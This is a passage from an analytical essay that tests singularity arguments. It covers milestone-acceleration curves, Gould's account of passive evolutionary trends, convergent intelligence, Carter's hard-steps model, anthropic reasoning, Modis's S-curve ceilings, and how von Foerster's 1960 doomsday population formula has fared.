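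The 2024 paper unintentionally adds to the doubt. In it, Korotayev fits a mirror-image curve to the early history of the universe, in which the rate of new stages is inversely proportional to the time since the Big Bang. The fit has an R² of 0.999996, and he calls the symmetry with life on Earth perfect. The same algebra explains this result. If the time since a starting date grows by a constant ratio *r* from each stage to the next, the rate is [1/(*r* − 1)]/*x*, where *x* is now the time since that date. The early universe cooled quickly at first and then more slowly, so there may be a physical reason for that spacing. But the fit alone doesn't show whether the spacing has a physical cause or comes from a habit of listing events by powers of ten.

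Modis and Panov agree much better on the spacing of their milestones than on which events the milestones are. If a law produced a definite series of great transitions, careful observers should tend to find the same ones. The mismatch between the events on the two lists therefore counts against Korotayev's conclusion at least as much as for it.

### Where the even spacing comes from

Real acceleration would space the transitions evenly on a logarithmic scale, but so would several habits of the people who list them, and there are signs of these habits in the data.

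The clearest example is how Modis groups events into milestones. His entry for 430 million years ago combines events that Sagan's calendar dates from 570 to 330 million years ago. That span of 240 million years is about as long as the time since the first dinosaurs, yet it counts as one milestone. The transistor and the internet, 45 years apart, count as two. Grouping events over long periods in the distant past and short ones near the present will produce shrinking gaps from almost any set of dates.

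The original lists, which Modis prints in an appendix, look different. *Britannica* has nine events from the arrival of plants on land, 420 million years ago, to the mass extinction of 66 million years ago. The gaps between them are 50, 10, 20, 60, 50, 30, 60 and 74 million years, so if anything they get longer. Modis himself observes that important events came at a fairly constant rate for almost 800 million years, from early multicellular life until about 20 million years ago. His overall curve rises because he joins seven bursts of acceleration, with level stretches between them.

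Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be filling in his calendar unit by unit. The calendar fits 15 billion years into one year, so a day represents 41 million years and a second represents 475. Sagan's events come about 41 million years apart from 620 million to 41 million years ago, and about 480 years apart from 4,800 to 500 years ago. The pace of history from the first Sumerian dynasties to the Renaissance therefore looks steady in this list, but the steadiness is as artificial as the acceleration in other lists.

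Panov's revolutions follow the divisions that specialists already use. The early ones mark the start of geological eras, and the next ones mark the start of shorter geological periods. The later ones mark changes in styles of stone tool and then the ages of written history. Specialists divide recent time more finely partly because more evidence survives from it. A list that moves from one set of divisions to the next will have shrinking gaps even if the pace of change is constant.

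The biologist PZ Myers objected to the choice of family tree. On Modis's list, nine milestones in a row, from the first primates to the first burials, include steps towards modern humans. Myers pointed out that one could draw up a similar series for cows, which might run from the first mammals through the even-toed hoofed animals, the ruminants and the cattle family to the domestic cow. Each group is a branch of the one before, so each is younger. On such a chart, cows would have kept pace with primates for most of the history of life, even though they never developed technology. A defender can reply that human ancestors are the right ones to follow if the aim is to explain human technology. That is a fair reason to study them, but it means abandoning the claim that evolution in general was speeding up.

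Schmidhuber himself raised perhaps the most damaging doubt about his series. He wondered whether people devote about the same amount of memory to each period but make the periods longer as they go back. The events of two to four lifetimes ago would then get as much space in history books as those of one to two lifetimes ago. One milestone for each doubling of age gives a rate of 2/*x*, almost exactly Korotayev's result for Modis's list, with an end date close to the time of writing.

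Forgetting could have this effect without any acceleration. Suppose important events have always happened at a steady rate, but an event's chance of being listed is inversely proportional to its age. The period from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago contains twice as many important events as the period from 500 to 1,000 years ago, but each of the older events is about half as likely to be remembered, so both periods contribute about the same number of milestones.

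If this is right, people in the past should have seen history converging on their own time. Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who notes Western printing around 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation about 24 years after that. The intervals halve, so the series converges around 1540. He also warns readers that he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see the convergence he predicts for 2040.

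Korotayev reports that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated when the acceleration of human history would reach its limit. One version of the calculation gave 1921, twelve years after he wrote, and the other gave 2025. The first date fits the view that the predicted limit moves with the date of writing, while the second fits the view that it stays fixed. A better test would take many lists of transitions from different centuries and check which pattern their end dates follow.

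### What Kurzweil's charts can show

The writer Kevin Kelly made a related criticism in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He started from a version of Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart that the blogger Kevin Drum had extended from about thirty years ago to the present. Drum had concluded that the Singularity should be on the doorstep already, not forty years away. Kelly thought that the same chart would have pointed to "now" at almost any time. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, he wrote, it would have shown a singularity happening in 1800. (Franklin had died ten years earlier, but the point stands.)

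Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that a chart with a logarithmic time axis cannot be extended. He is right, because the axis shows years before the present. Each further step to the right covers nine-tenths of the remaining time, from ten years ago to one year ago, then to five weeks ago, so the steps never reach the present. He added that the charts were meant only to show that paradigm shifts, meaning changes of basic method, had accelerated. Used in this more modest way, the charts cannot supply a date for the Singularity.

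Kelly's criticism goes slightly too far. If the rate of milestones followed a hyperbola ending in 2029, the typical gap between milestones in 1800 would have been about 110 years. A careful observer at that time would have found the gaps levelling off near that length instead of shrinking towards zero. Franklin's chart would have pointed to 1800 only if he had filled it with recent events that seemed important to him, as Schmidhuber's imaginary historian does. So the criticism depends on how people choose events, not only on the shape of the curve.

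Kurzweil was accused of picking events to suit his argument. In the 2005 book he responded by plotting milestones from fifteen other sources, including *Britannica*, the museum and Sagan, and together they again fell roughly along a straight line. Other writers have reached similar results. *Empirical Evidence for a Law of Information Growth* (2001), for example, finds that the accepted major changes in the Earth, life, culture and technology follow a single growth law.

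Combining many lists answers the charge that the pattern reflects one man's taste, but it cannot remove a bias that all the list-makers share. As Schmidhuber noted, Kurzweil's historians are all from our own time, so they look back from nearly the same point. The lists are also not fully independent. Modis says that four of Kurzweil's charts present the data behind his 28 milestones, and the first twelve of his thirteen lists had influenced the thirteenth.

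The lists also agree less well when taken one at a time. Modis fitted an S-curve to 13 "critical transitions" from a book by Richard Coren and found that change was fastest around 1860, whereas his own list had put the peak around 1990. He called this exceptionally good agreement for such a short list, but admitted that the closeness must be partly luck and said that other short lists generally agreed much less well.

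Modis (2025) later took up the memory problem himself in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. He recalls being told that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone will have heard of Facebook in a thousand years. He concedes that fading memory alone could explain the exponential pattern. But he thinks people would remember a handful of the most important events for 700,000 years, and that they are unlikely to have forgotten any such event since the Renaissance, the period that most affects his forecasts.

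This reply addresses whether events are forgotten, but not how to choose which ones count as milestones. Historians remember the First World War, but a list-maker still has to decide whether it is a milestone, part of a larger one or neither. Modis's own decisions have changed. His earlier list dates the domestication of fire to 325,000 years ago and his new one to 700,000. In the paper on entropy he reported no milestone in the previous 25 years, although an exponential forecast was for five by 2021. In 2025 he counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as equal in importance to the internet. He may well be right about AI, but he made the judgement within two years of the event, when importance is hardest to judge.

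### Measures that do not depend on a list

A fair test needs a quantity that can be measured by the same rule in every period, without first deciding which events were important. Modis's "complexity" does not qualify, because he calculates it entirely from the dates of his milestones. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, then assumes that all milestones are equally important. The complexity each milestone adds is therefore 1 divided by the following gap, in arbitrary units. Modis acknowledges that nobody has a practical way to measure complexity directly, and quotes Kelly asking whether a cucumber is more complex than a Cadillac.

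World population is a much better test of acceleration than a list of milestones, because census-takers and historians estimate it without having to choose which events count. Kremer's growth rates support the claim that human history has accelerated. Korotayev finds that a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2027 fits the population estimates from 1000 to 1970 with an R² of 0.996, although population growth has slowed since the early 1970s.

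He regards this as strong confirmation of the curves for milestones. He also cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, about the same factor by which the gaps between revolutions shrank. This match follows from the two curves. If population equals a constant divided by the time left, and the time left shrinks by a factor of 2.67 between milestones, then population must grow by a factor of 2.67 between them. Any events with the same spacing would pass this test, whether or not they were important. Korotayev himself attributes the close agreement of the end dates largely to coincidence.

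Even Kremer's population estimates go back only a million years, about one four-thousandth of the history of life. For the rest, biologists would need a different measure, such as the number of cell types in the most complex organisms or the rate at which new groups appear, corrected for the poorer survival of old fossils. The answer could depend heavily on which measure they chose. Panov himself says that all the modern phyla, the broadest divisions of the animal kingdom, date from the Cambrian explosion, so a count of new phyla would show almost no animal evolution in the 500 million years since.

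## Does evolution tend toward intelligence?

Even if evolution has sped up, the fifth premise also requires that it raises intelligence. Life began with single cells and now includes people, so the maximum level of intelligence has plainly increased greatly, but the cause is disputed. If something pushes evolution toward intelligence, there is some reason to expect further increases. However, the maximum could also have risen without any such push.

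### Driven and passive trends

In a driven trend, most lineages change in the same direction. In a passive trend, lineages change in all directions but start near a limit that none can cross, so the group as a whole can spread only away from that limit.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained the growth of complexity as passive spread in *Full House* (1996). Life had to begin close to the simplest form that can live. Gould called this limit the "left wall" of a graph of complexity in a 1994 article for Scientific American. A few lineages have become more complex since life began. Many others have become simpler, as parasites often do, but this does not extend the range of complexity because other organisms were already that simple.

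Imagine 1,000 lineages that all start at level 0, the simplest possible. At each step, every lineage has an equal chance of moving up or down one level, except that a lineage at level 0 stays there instead of moving down.

| Steps | Average level | Typical level of the most complex lineage | Lineages at level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 12 | 196 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 33 | 80 |
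| 400 | 15.5 | 67 | 40 |

The average and the maximum both keep rising, although no lineage is ever more likely than not to become more complex. Level 0 is the most common level in every row. The maximum rises more and more slowly, since quadrupling the number of steps only doubles it, so passive spread of this kind does not produce acceleration.

If every move instead has a 60% chance of being upward, the average after 100 steps is about 22, and only about two of the 1,000 lineages are at level 0. A driven trend tends to empty the bottom of the range, but the simplest forms of life are still abundant. Gould (1995), in *The Pattern of Life's History*, pointed out that all life was single-celled for five-sixths of its history, and argued that life's most common level of complexity has never changed.

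The survival of bacteria does not rule out a consistent direction of change in some smaller group. Biologists look for one by studying groups far from the lower limit, or by comparing ancestors with their descendants and counting the changes in each direction. Horses stayed between about 10 and 50 kilograms for the first 35 million years of their history. Over the next 20 million, some lines grew, some stayed the same and some shrank, although horses were long used as a standard example of steady growth. If only a dwarf line had survived, few people would have noticed a trend towards larger horses.

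Among primates, too, a forecast of further gains in intelligence has some basis if most lineages have been under pressure to become more intelligent. If they have only spread out in intelligence from a low starting point, a species at the top of the range is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

A critical review, *The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity*, objects that in Gould's account organisms merely "wander" into complexity without natural selection. But passive spread does not require random causes. Natural selection might favour bigger brains in one lineage and smaller ones in another, and the overall pattern could still look like a random walk. The blog post *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* complains instead that Gould misrepresented other biologists as naive believers in progress.

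There are also good reasons why selection often works against intelligence. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) notes that a better brain can use more energy and take longer to mature, and these disadvantages may outweigh the benefits. Animals that usually die young have little time to benefit from learning. Human ancestors may well have been under strong pressure to become more intelligent, as Yudkowsky's argument from the energy brains use suggests, but that would be a driven trend in one small branch of the evolutionary tree.

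### Octopuses, crows and apes

Gould thought that the appearance of humans depended on a long chain of accidents and was not to be expected. Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who had studied some of the fossils behind Gould's view, concluded nearly the opposite in *Life's Solution* (2003). His evidence was convergence, in which lineages independently evolve similar solutions to similar problems. Eyes that form images, for example, have evolved perhaps 40 times. If intelligence is also a good solution that many lineages can reach, something like a human was likely to appear eventually.

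The octopus is the most striking example. Its last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they remember, signal to each other visually and use tools. Crows and humans last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from that of humans about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

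These cases are good evidence that memory, learning and simple tool use are not flukes, but weaker evidence about human intelligence, which none of these animals has. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat people at chess but cannot easily be adapted to other tasks. An octopus brain may similarly work in a way that evolution cannot extend to science or engineering.

The lineages are also less independent than they look. They all inherited nerve cells, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once, and they may have inherited other useful features that nobody has identified. Similarly, the many kinds of eye use related light-sensitive proteins and some of the same regulatory genes, including *PAX6*, whose fly version is the *Eyeless* gene that made eyes grow on wings. One lucky early development could therefore have made all the later, apparently independent successes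 possible.

Apes are a harder case for both sides. They are highly intelligent, but they inherited much of that intelligence from recent ancestors they share with humans, so it adds little evidence of convergence. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans since the two lines separated, about six million years ago, and have not developed advanced technology, so a brain as good as theirs evidently does not lead to it automatically.

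Conway Morris's side can fairly reply that the first species to reach this level may usually prevent a second from doing so. Humans are the dominant toolmakers and may have helped drive other human species, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction. If the first species does usually block others, the fact that only one has succeeded is weak evidence of how hard the last step was.

### Why the major transitions are not a ladder

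The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry offered a different account of how complexity grows in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They listed eight changes in how living things store and pass on information. In many of them, units that had reproduced separately became parts of a larger unit and could then reproduce only as part of it. The complex cell, for example, probably formed when a bacterium came to live inside another single-celled organism. Turchin's metasystem transitions are similar, but he placed them in a sequence that leads to human thought and culture.

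The biologists' list does not form such a sequence. Mills, Macalady and colleagues explain in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) that critics found the original eight transitions too different in kind to belong on one list. Many biologists now reserve the term "major transition" for changes that join free-living individuals into a new kind of individual. The last of the eight, the change from primate societies to human societies with language, does not meet that definition.

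On that definition, some of the transitions have nothing to do with human intelligence. One produced the Portuguese man o' war, a jellyfish-like colony whose members act as parts of one body. Another occurred in naked mole-rats, which live in colonies somewhat as ants do. Plants became multicellular without developing a brain. Conversely, the evolution of photosynthesis that releases oxygen was essential for humans but is not a major transition. Small units have joined into bigger ones on many branches of the tree of life, including the one that humans are on.

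### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that human-like intelligence is probably very rare. He started from a coincidence. Humans appeared when the Earth was about five billion years old, which is about half of the ten billion years that the Sun will shine steadily, although biological evolution and the burning of a star seem unrelated.

Carter compared three possibilities for the average time that intelligence would need to evolve on a planet like Earth.

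- If it is far shorter than the life of the star, most observers should find themselves on young planets, and we do not.
- If it is about the same, the match is an unexplained coincidence.
- If it is far longer, nearly all planets fail, but any that succeed must do so before their star makes them uninhabitable, and will probably do so late.

He chose the third. It relies on an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some histories produce observers who can look back on them. Everyone who asks how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did, so its evolution here is weak evidence of how often it evolves.

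To explain the long average time, Carter proposed that evolution had to pass one or more "hard steps", each unlikely to occur in the time available. Suppose there are *n* steps, and each has a small, constant chance per year of occurring once the previous one has. The probability that all of them occur within time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. On the rare planets where all the steps occur within the habitable time *T*, they divide *T* into *n* + 1 periods of equal average length, counting the time left over at the end. With five steps and 5.5 billion habitable years, each period averages about 900 million years.

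The equal spacing is surprising, because some steps may be far harder than others. Robin Hanson compared the process to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour, where people hear only about the successful attempts. Suppose the last three locks would normally take one, ten and a hundred hours. In one successful attempt, they took 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take only about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt. So a step that took evolution only a few hundred million years may still have been extraordinarily unlikely.

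The model does limit how many such steps are plausible. By current estimates, the Earth will remain habitable for only about another billion years, so humans appeared when roughly 80% of its habitable time had passed. The chance of finishing that early is 0.8^7, or 21%, with seven hard steps, and about 1% with twenty. Carter first proposed one or two steps and raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

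Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. This spacing fits the model well, though advocates of hard steps proposed these candidates. Unlike the lists of milestones, these supposedly decisive steps toward humans show no clear acceleration.

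### A planet that had to become habitable

In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues challenge the first stage of Carter's reasoning. Carter found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed intelligence by billions of years if it evolved easily. They reply that geologists can easily name a cause, which is that the Earth was unfit for people for most of its history.

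Their main example is oxygen. The air had almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and the level did not settle near its present value until 420 to 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's level. Open fires, and any industry that depends on them, need about 88%. On these figures, the Earth has been suitable for human life for only about the last 9% of its history.

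The researchers also question whether an event that happened once must have been unlikely. They give three other explanations:

- Evidence of other origins may have disappeared. Most plants and algae owe their photosynthesis to one ancient partnership between a complex cell and a bacterium. A few species of amoeba formed a similar partnership about 100 million years ago. If they had done so a billion years earlier and then died out, nobody would know.
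- The first success may block later ones. Once one group of organisms uses a resource well, newcomers that use it badly have little chance.
- A success may destroy the conditions that made it possible. Life probably needed air without oxygen in order to begin, and living things later filled the air with oxygen.

This is a serious alternative, but the researchers do not claim to have ruled out hard steps. A lack of oxygen explains why people could not have lived a billion years ago, but not why any animal should develop human intelligence once the air is suitable. Part of Carter's coincidence also remains unexplained, because there is no obvious reason why the chemistry of air and rock should take a large part of a star's lifetime to prepare a planet for intelligent life. Mills and colleagues suggest that oxygen may have accumulated more slowly on Earth than on other inhabited planets. They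 also accept that if the rise of oxygen was unlikely, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological.

Their account gives limited support to the claim that earlier stages of life help bring about later ones, since bacteria produced the oxygen that animals need. But nearly two billion years passed between the first lasting rise in oxygen and levels high enough for people, so one stage can be necessary for the next without bringing it on quickly.

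Astronomers may be able to test whether the evolution of intelligence depends on hard steps. If there are no hard steps, most Earth-like planets that are old enough should have oxygen-rich air, and signs of technology should be common on them. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of any life should be rare.

Two papers from 2026 respond differently to the reassessment. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* says the reassessment has weakened "Grabby Aliens", a model by Hanson and others of how civilisations spread through space, by questioning its assumption about evolution. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* describes the alternative but still examines the genetic code and symbolic language as bottlenecks, which are close to the two hard steps Carter first suggested.

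Evidence about how life began does not settle whether evolution tends toward intelligence. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) argues that life starts quickly on planets like ours, but treats the rate at which intelligence evolves as unknown. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) concludes that life's early start on Earth does not rule out life being rare. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve after life begins, most observers will find that life started early on their own planet, even if early starts are unusual.

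### Does evolution show that people can build intelligent machines?

Chalmers argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do it too. Shulman and Bostrom examine how the selection effect bears on this argument by comparing two extreme cases. In "Non-hard Intelligence", small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level minds. In "Hard Intelligence", only one such planet in 10^1000 does. In either case, people on a planet where intelligence evolved would look back on an ancestry that led to it.

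Whether our existence favours one case over the other depends on a disputed question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom introduce it with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You wake in one of the rooms and learn that its number is between 1 and 10.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Once you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads is 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people would be after tails. The probability of heads is therefore 100/101.

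Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence that many observers exist. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning the number exactly cancels this advantage, so the two outcomes become equally likely.

The two assumptions give very different answers when applied to evolution. Under self-sampling with a group such as "evolved intelligent beings", every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved on ours favours neither case. Under self-indication, someone who starts out thinking the two cases equally likely should end up considering Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because it would produce that many times as many observers like us. Almost no evidence from biology could outweigh those odds. Shulman and Bostrom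 remark that someone who reasons this way should bet ten billion dollars against a cent on Non-hard Intelligence, even if the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable.

Many people will distrust the assumption because it lets someone settle a question about fossils and planets almost without looking at them. Brewer and colleagues propose a method that avoids this. Suppose *N* observers exist and each has a tiny chance *ε* of having exactly your memories. The probability that someone with your memories exists is about *Nε*, and the probability that a random choice among the observers picks that person is 1/*N*. Multiplying these gives about *ε*, which does not depend on *N*, so your existence alone does not favour a universe with more observers.

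Without support from self-indication, the argument depends on details of the evolutionary record. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find every step in their own ancestry, but not that they will find the same abilities in octopuses and crows. Convergence is therefore evidence that those abilities are fairly easy to evolve, at least once nerve cells exist. Timing also supports the argument, because if there were only a few hard steps in more than four billion years, very probably no more than one occurred in the six million years since human and chimpanzee ancestors separated. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that self-sampling gives a mixed picture, with perhaps moderate support for the view that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

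They add an important exception. If the first kind of nervous system to evolve usually takes over, and only a rare kind can develop into a human brain, most planets would reach a dead end early, but the history of a successful planet would look normal. Neither the timing nor the other animals that inherited the same nervous system would reveal how rare it was.

Even if intelligence was easy to evolve, repeating the process on a computer might take too much computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that all the animals alive at one time have about 10^25 nerve cells. To simulate a billion years of their evolution in one year, a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, compared with 10^16 for the fastest machine of the time. (At one operation per second for each cell, the low end should be about 10^34, so the gap was probably wider.) A century of progress at the rate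 they assumed would have increased computing speed by a factor of only 10^15. Engineers could reduce the computation needed by selecting directly for intelligence, but the researchers could not say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. They therefore put more weight on the looser argument that a problem blind evolution could solve is probably not too hard for people.

### Possible, or on its way?

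Evolution shows that human-level intelligence is possible, because the brain is a physical object made by a physical process. This holds even if such intelligence almost never evolves. Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft. The comparison supports the hope of building an intelligent machine, but it doesn't show how capable that machine could be, just as the evolution of birds is no guide to the speed of a jet.

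To show that intelligence will keep increasing, an advocate needs to identify a cause that is still operating. Passive spread does not provide one, and convergence shows at most that several lineages can reach a certain level of intelligence. The biological record also does not show how far above the human level a mind can go, because no known species has exceeded it.

An advocate can reply that the push toward greater intelligence began with people. Companies want more capable machines, pay engineers to build them and test the results. This is a driven trend with a known cause, and it could continue even if human intelligence was a fluke. But it began decades ago rather than billions of years ago, and how long it lasts depends on how much each further improvement costs.

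## Does the acceleration level off?

The fourth premise requires only that any ceiling on growth be well above the human level. Early growth looks much the same whatever the ceiling, so critics have tried to estimate the ceiling from theory. The dates predicted in several forecasts of runaway growth have also now arrived.

### A ceiling seven times higher

Theodore Modis, who compiled the milestones behind some of Kurzweil's charts, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that natural growth, like that of rabbits in a fenced field, follows an S-curve rather than the exponential curve of an explosion.

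Modis tries to work out how much growth remains in a trend that still looks exponential. Let *M* be the ceiling, *t*₀ the date when growth is halfway there and *α* the growth rate at the start, and write *u* for e^(*α*(*t* − *t*₀)). The S-curve is then

*L* = *M u*/(1 + *u*).

Long before the halfway date, *u* is tiny, so the S-curve *L* is almost the same as the exponential *E* = *M u*. Their ratio is *E*/*L* = 1 + *u*, so the exponential is higher than the S-curve by the fraction *u*. The share of the ceiling already reached is *L*/*M* = *u*/(1 + *u*).

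Modis thinks most people would agree that the two curves can no longer be confused once they differ by 15%. At that point *u* is 0.15 and the share is 0.15/1.15, or 13%. The ceiling is therefore 7.7 times the present level, which he gives as about seven. (He describes the 15% as a share of the ceiling, but his figures are shares of the current level.)

The same formula gives very different ceilings for other gaps.

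| Exponential exceeds S-curve by | Share of ceiling reached | Ceiling as a multiple of the present level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,001 |
| 1% | 1% | 101 |
| 5% | 4.8% | 21 |
| 15% | 13% | 7.7 |
| 50% | 33% | 3 |
| 100% | 50% | 2 |

The arithmetic is right, but a sevenfold ceiling follows only if the trend is at the 15% point today. If nobody can see a gap yet, the trend may be in any of the upper rows. A trend that still looks exponential therefore suggests a ceiling of *at least* seven or eight times the present level.

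Modis needs a second argument to set an upper limit. Kurzweil writes that many technologies are approaching the "knee" of their curves, where growth seems to take off. Modis points out that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the graph's vertical scale changes. He reinterprets the knee as the point when growth begins to seriously affect society, and argues that nothing can have such an effect before it reaches about 10% of its final size. For example, a rabbit may still eat a tree seedling that is below 10% of its final height. On this view, technology that is already changing society can grow at most tenfold.

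But the effect of something depends on its current size, not on its share of its eventual size. Floodwater a metre deep ruins a house whether the flood will peak at two metres or at twenty. Modis's own examples also fall below his limit. He suggests putting the knee of American oil production in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport. Cumulative production was then only 7% of his estimated ceiling. For world population, he puts the knee at 8%.

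The oil figures also show that a ceiling can go undetected for decades. An exponential fitted the data from 1859 to 1951 as well as an S-curve did, and by 1951 production had reached about 20% of the ceiling.

World population is an even better warning that an S-curve's ceiling can depend on which years are fitted. Modis fitted one S-curve to the years 1900 to 2009 and found that growth was already flattening. In a later paper he projected around 9 billion people by 2040, with the population nearly stable. When he and a colleague instead used data from the year 0 to 2000, they got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in about the year 2700, give or take 75%. The second ceiling is nearly 200 times the first. Modis calls forecasts for 2700 more suitable for fiction, but the longer record contains more data, and the fit's only fault is that it misses a recent slowdown.

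### When one S-curve follows another

According to Modis, Kurzweil responds to this kind of criticism by agreeing that exponential trends must eventually become S-curves, but he thinks this will happen so long after the Singularity that it makes no practical difference. Until then, he expects a new S-curve to begin whenever an old one flattens. American oil output, for example, fell for most of the four decades after 1970, then passed its old peak in 2018 because companies had learned to extract oil from shale.

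Modis answers that a series of S-curves usually forms a larger S-curve, which also flattens. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy's railways spread in three waves. Both series ended, but people could have foreseen those limits without the curves, because there are only so many stable elements and so much land in Italy. Nobody knows how many ways there are to build a computer. The examples show that a series of methods can run out, which Kurzweil accepts, but they don't show that computing methods will run out soon.

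Modis also proposes a way to estimate how far a series of waves has progressed. In his model, waves are largest and longest near the middle of the series, then become smaller and shorter. He imagines a worker loading computers into trucks who notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. By Modis's calculation, the worker could conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted.

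Modis tried this on Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest before the next version replaced it. Vista lasted 57% as long, and Windows 7 would last 53% as long if Windows 8 appeared in 2012, which it did. He concluded that Windows was between 69% and 80% exhausted and would reach its end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 lasted more than six years, longer than XP, so the shortening he relied on did not continue.

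More fundamentally, Modis interprets rapid succession inconsistently. When products follow each other quickly, he assumes that each adds little and that the technology is nearly exhausted, but when milestones do, he assumes that all are equally important and calculates that each adds more complexity than the last. He could defend either assumption with an independent measure of what each step added, but he has none for the milestones.

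Lack of demand might also limit computing power. Kurzweil imagined an ultimate computer performing 10^50 calculations per second or more. Modis expects computing to fall short of this by at least 25 powers of ten, mostly because people will not want more, just as they no longer ask for thinner pocket calculators. His limit would still allow 10^25 calculations per second, a billion times Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain, which is high enough to leave the fourth premise intact.

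### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

One formula for runaway growth reached its final date in November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The curve that fitted them best was

*N* = 179 billion/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. This is almost the same hyperbola that Kremer's feedback between people and inventions later produced. The typical difference between the curve and the estimates was about 7%, a close fit for two thousand years of uncertain figures.

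The researchers also explained why people might differ from other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth and the population follows an S-curve. People can communicate and form coalitions, so humanity might act, in game-theory terms, as a single player against nature and become stronger as it grows. The formula expresses this as a percentage growth rate that rises almost in proportion to the population.

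They calculated, in fun, that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. Running the formula backwards puts a solitary "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The exact day was also a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper gives a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, from the middle of 2021 to the middle of 2032.

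Von Foerster did not expect an infinite number of people, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* said so when the paper appeared. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing it with him and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek warning that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits did. The outcome therefore tests the formula more than it tests what its inventors believed.

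The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

World population stayed ahead of the formula for about thirty years. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993.

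Korotayev, however, dates the break to the early 1970s. The two dates are compatible because one concerns the number of people and the other its growth. According to the formula, annual growth should have passed 2% in about 1977 and 4% in about 2002, but Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that it peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper came out. The population was then well above the formula's curve, which did not catch up until the 1990s. For some twenty years after the acceleration ended, anyone who checked only the total population would have thought the formula was still working.

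The cause was a fall in births. Von Foerster and his colleagues had considered this possibility and calculated that a stable population would require about half the 1960 birth rate and an average family of just over two children. They thought the necessary control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", would be extraordinarily difficult to set up, and mentioned proposals for laws and heavy taxes on large families. The global birth rate has since fallen by roughly half, as Shendruk notes, and most countries needed no such laws. Modis attributes the change mainly to rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than have more children. By October 2026, dozens of countries were worried about too few births, as DeGeurin (2026) reports in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

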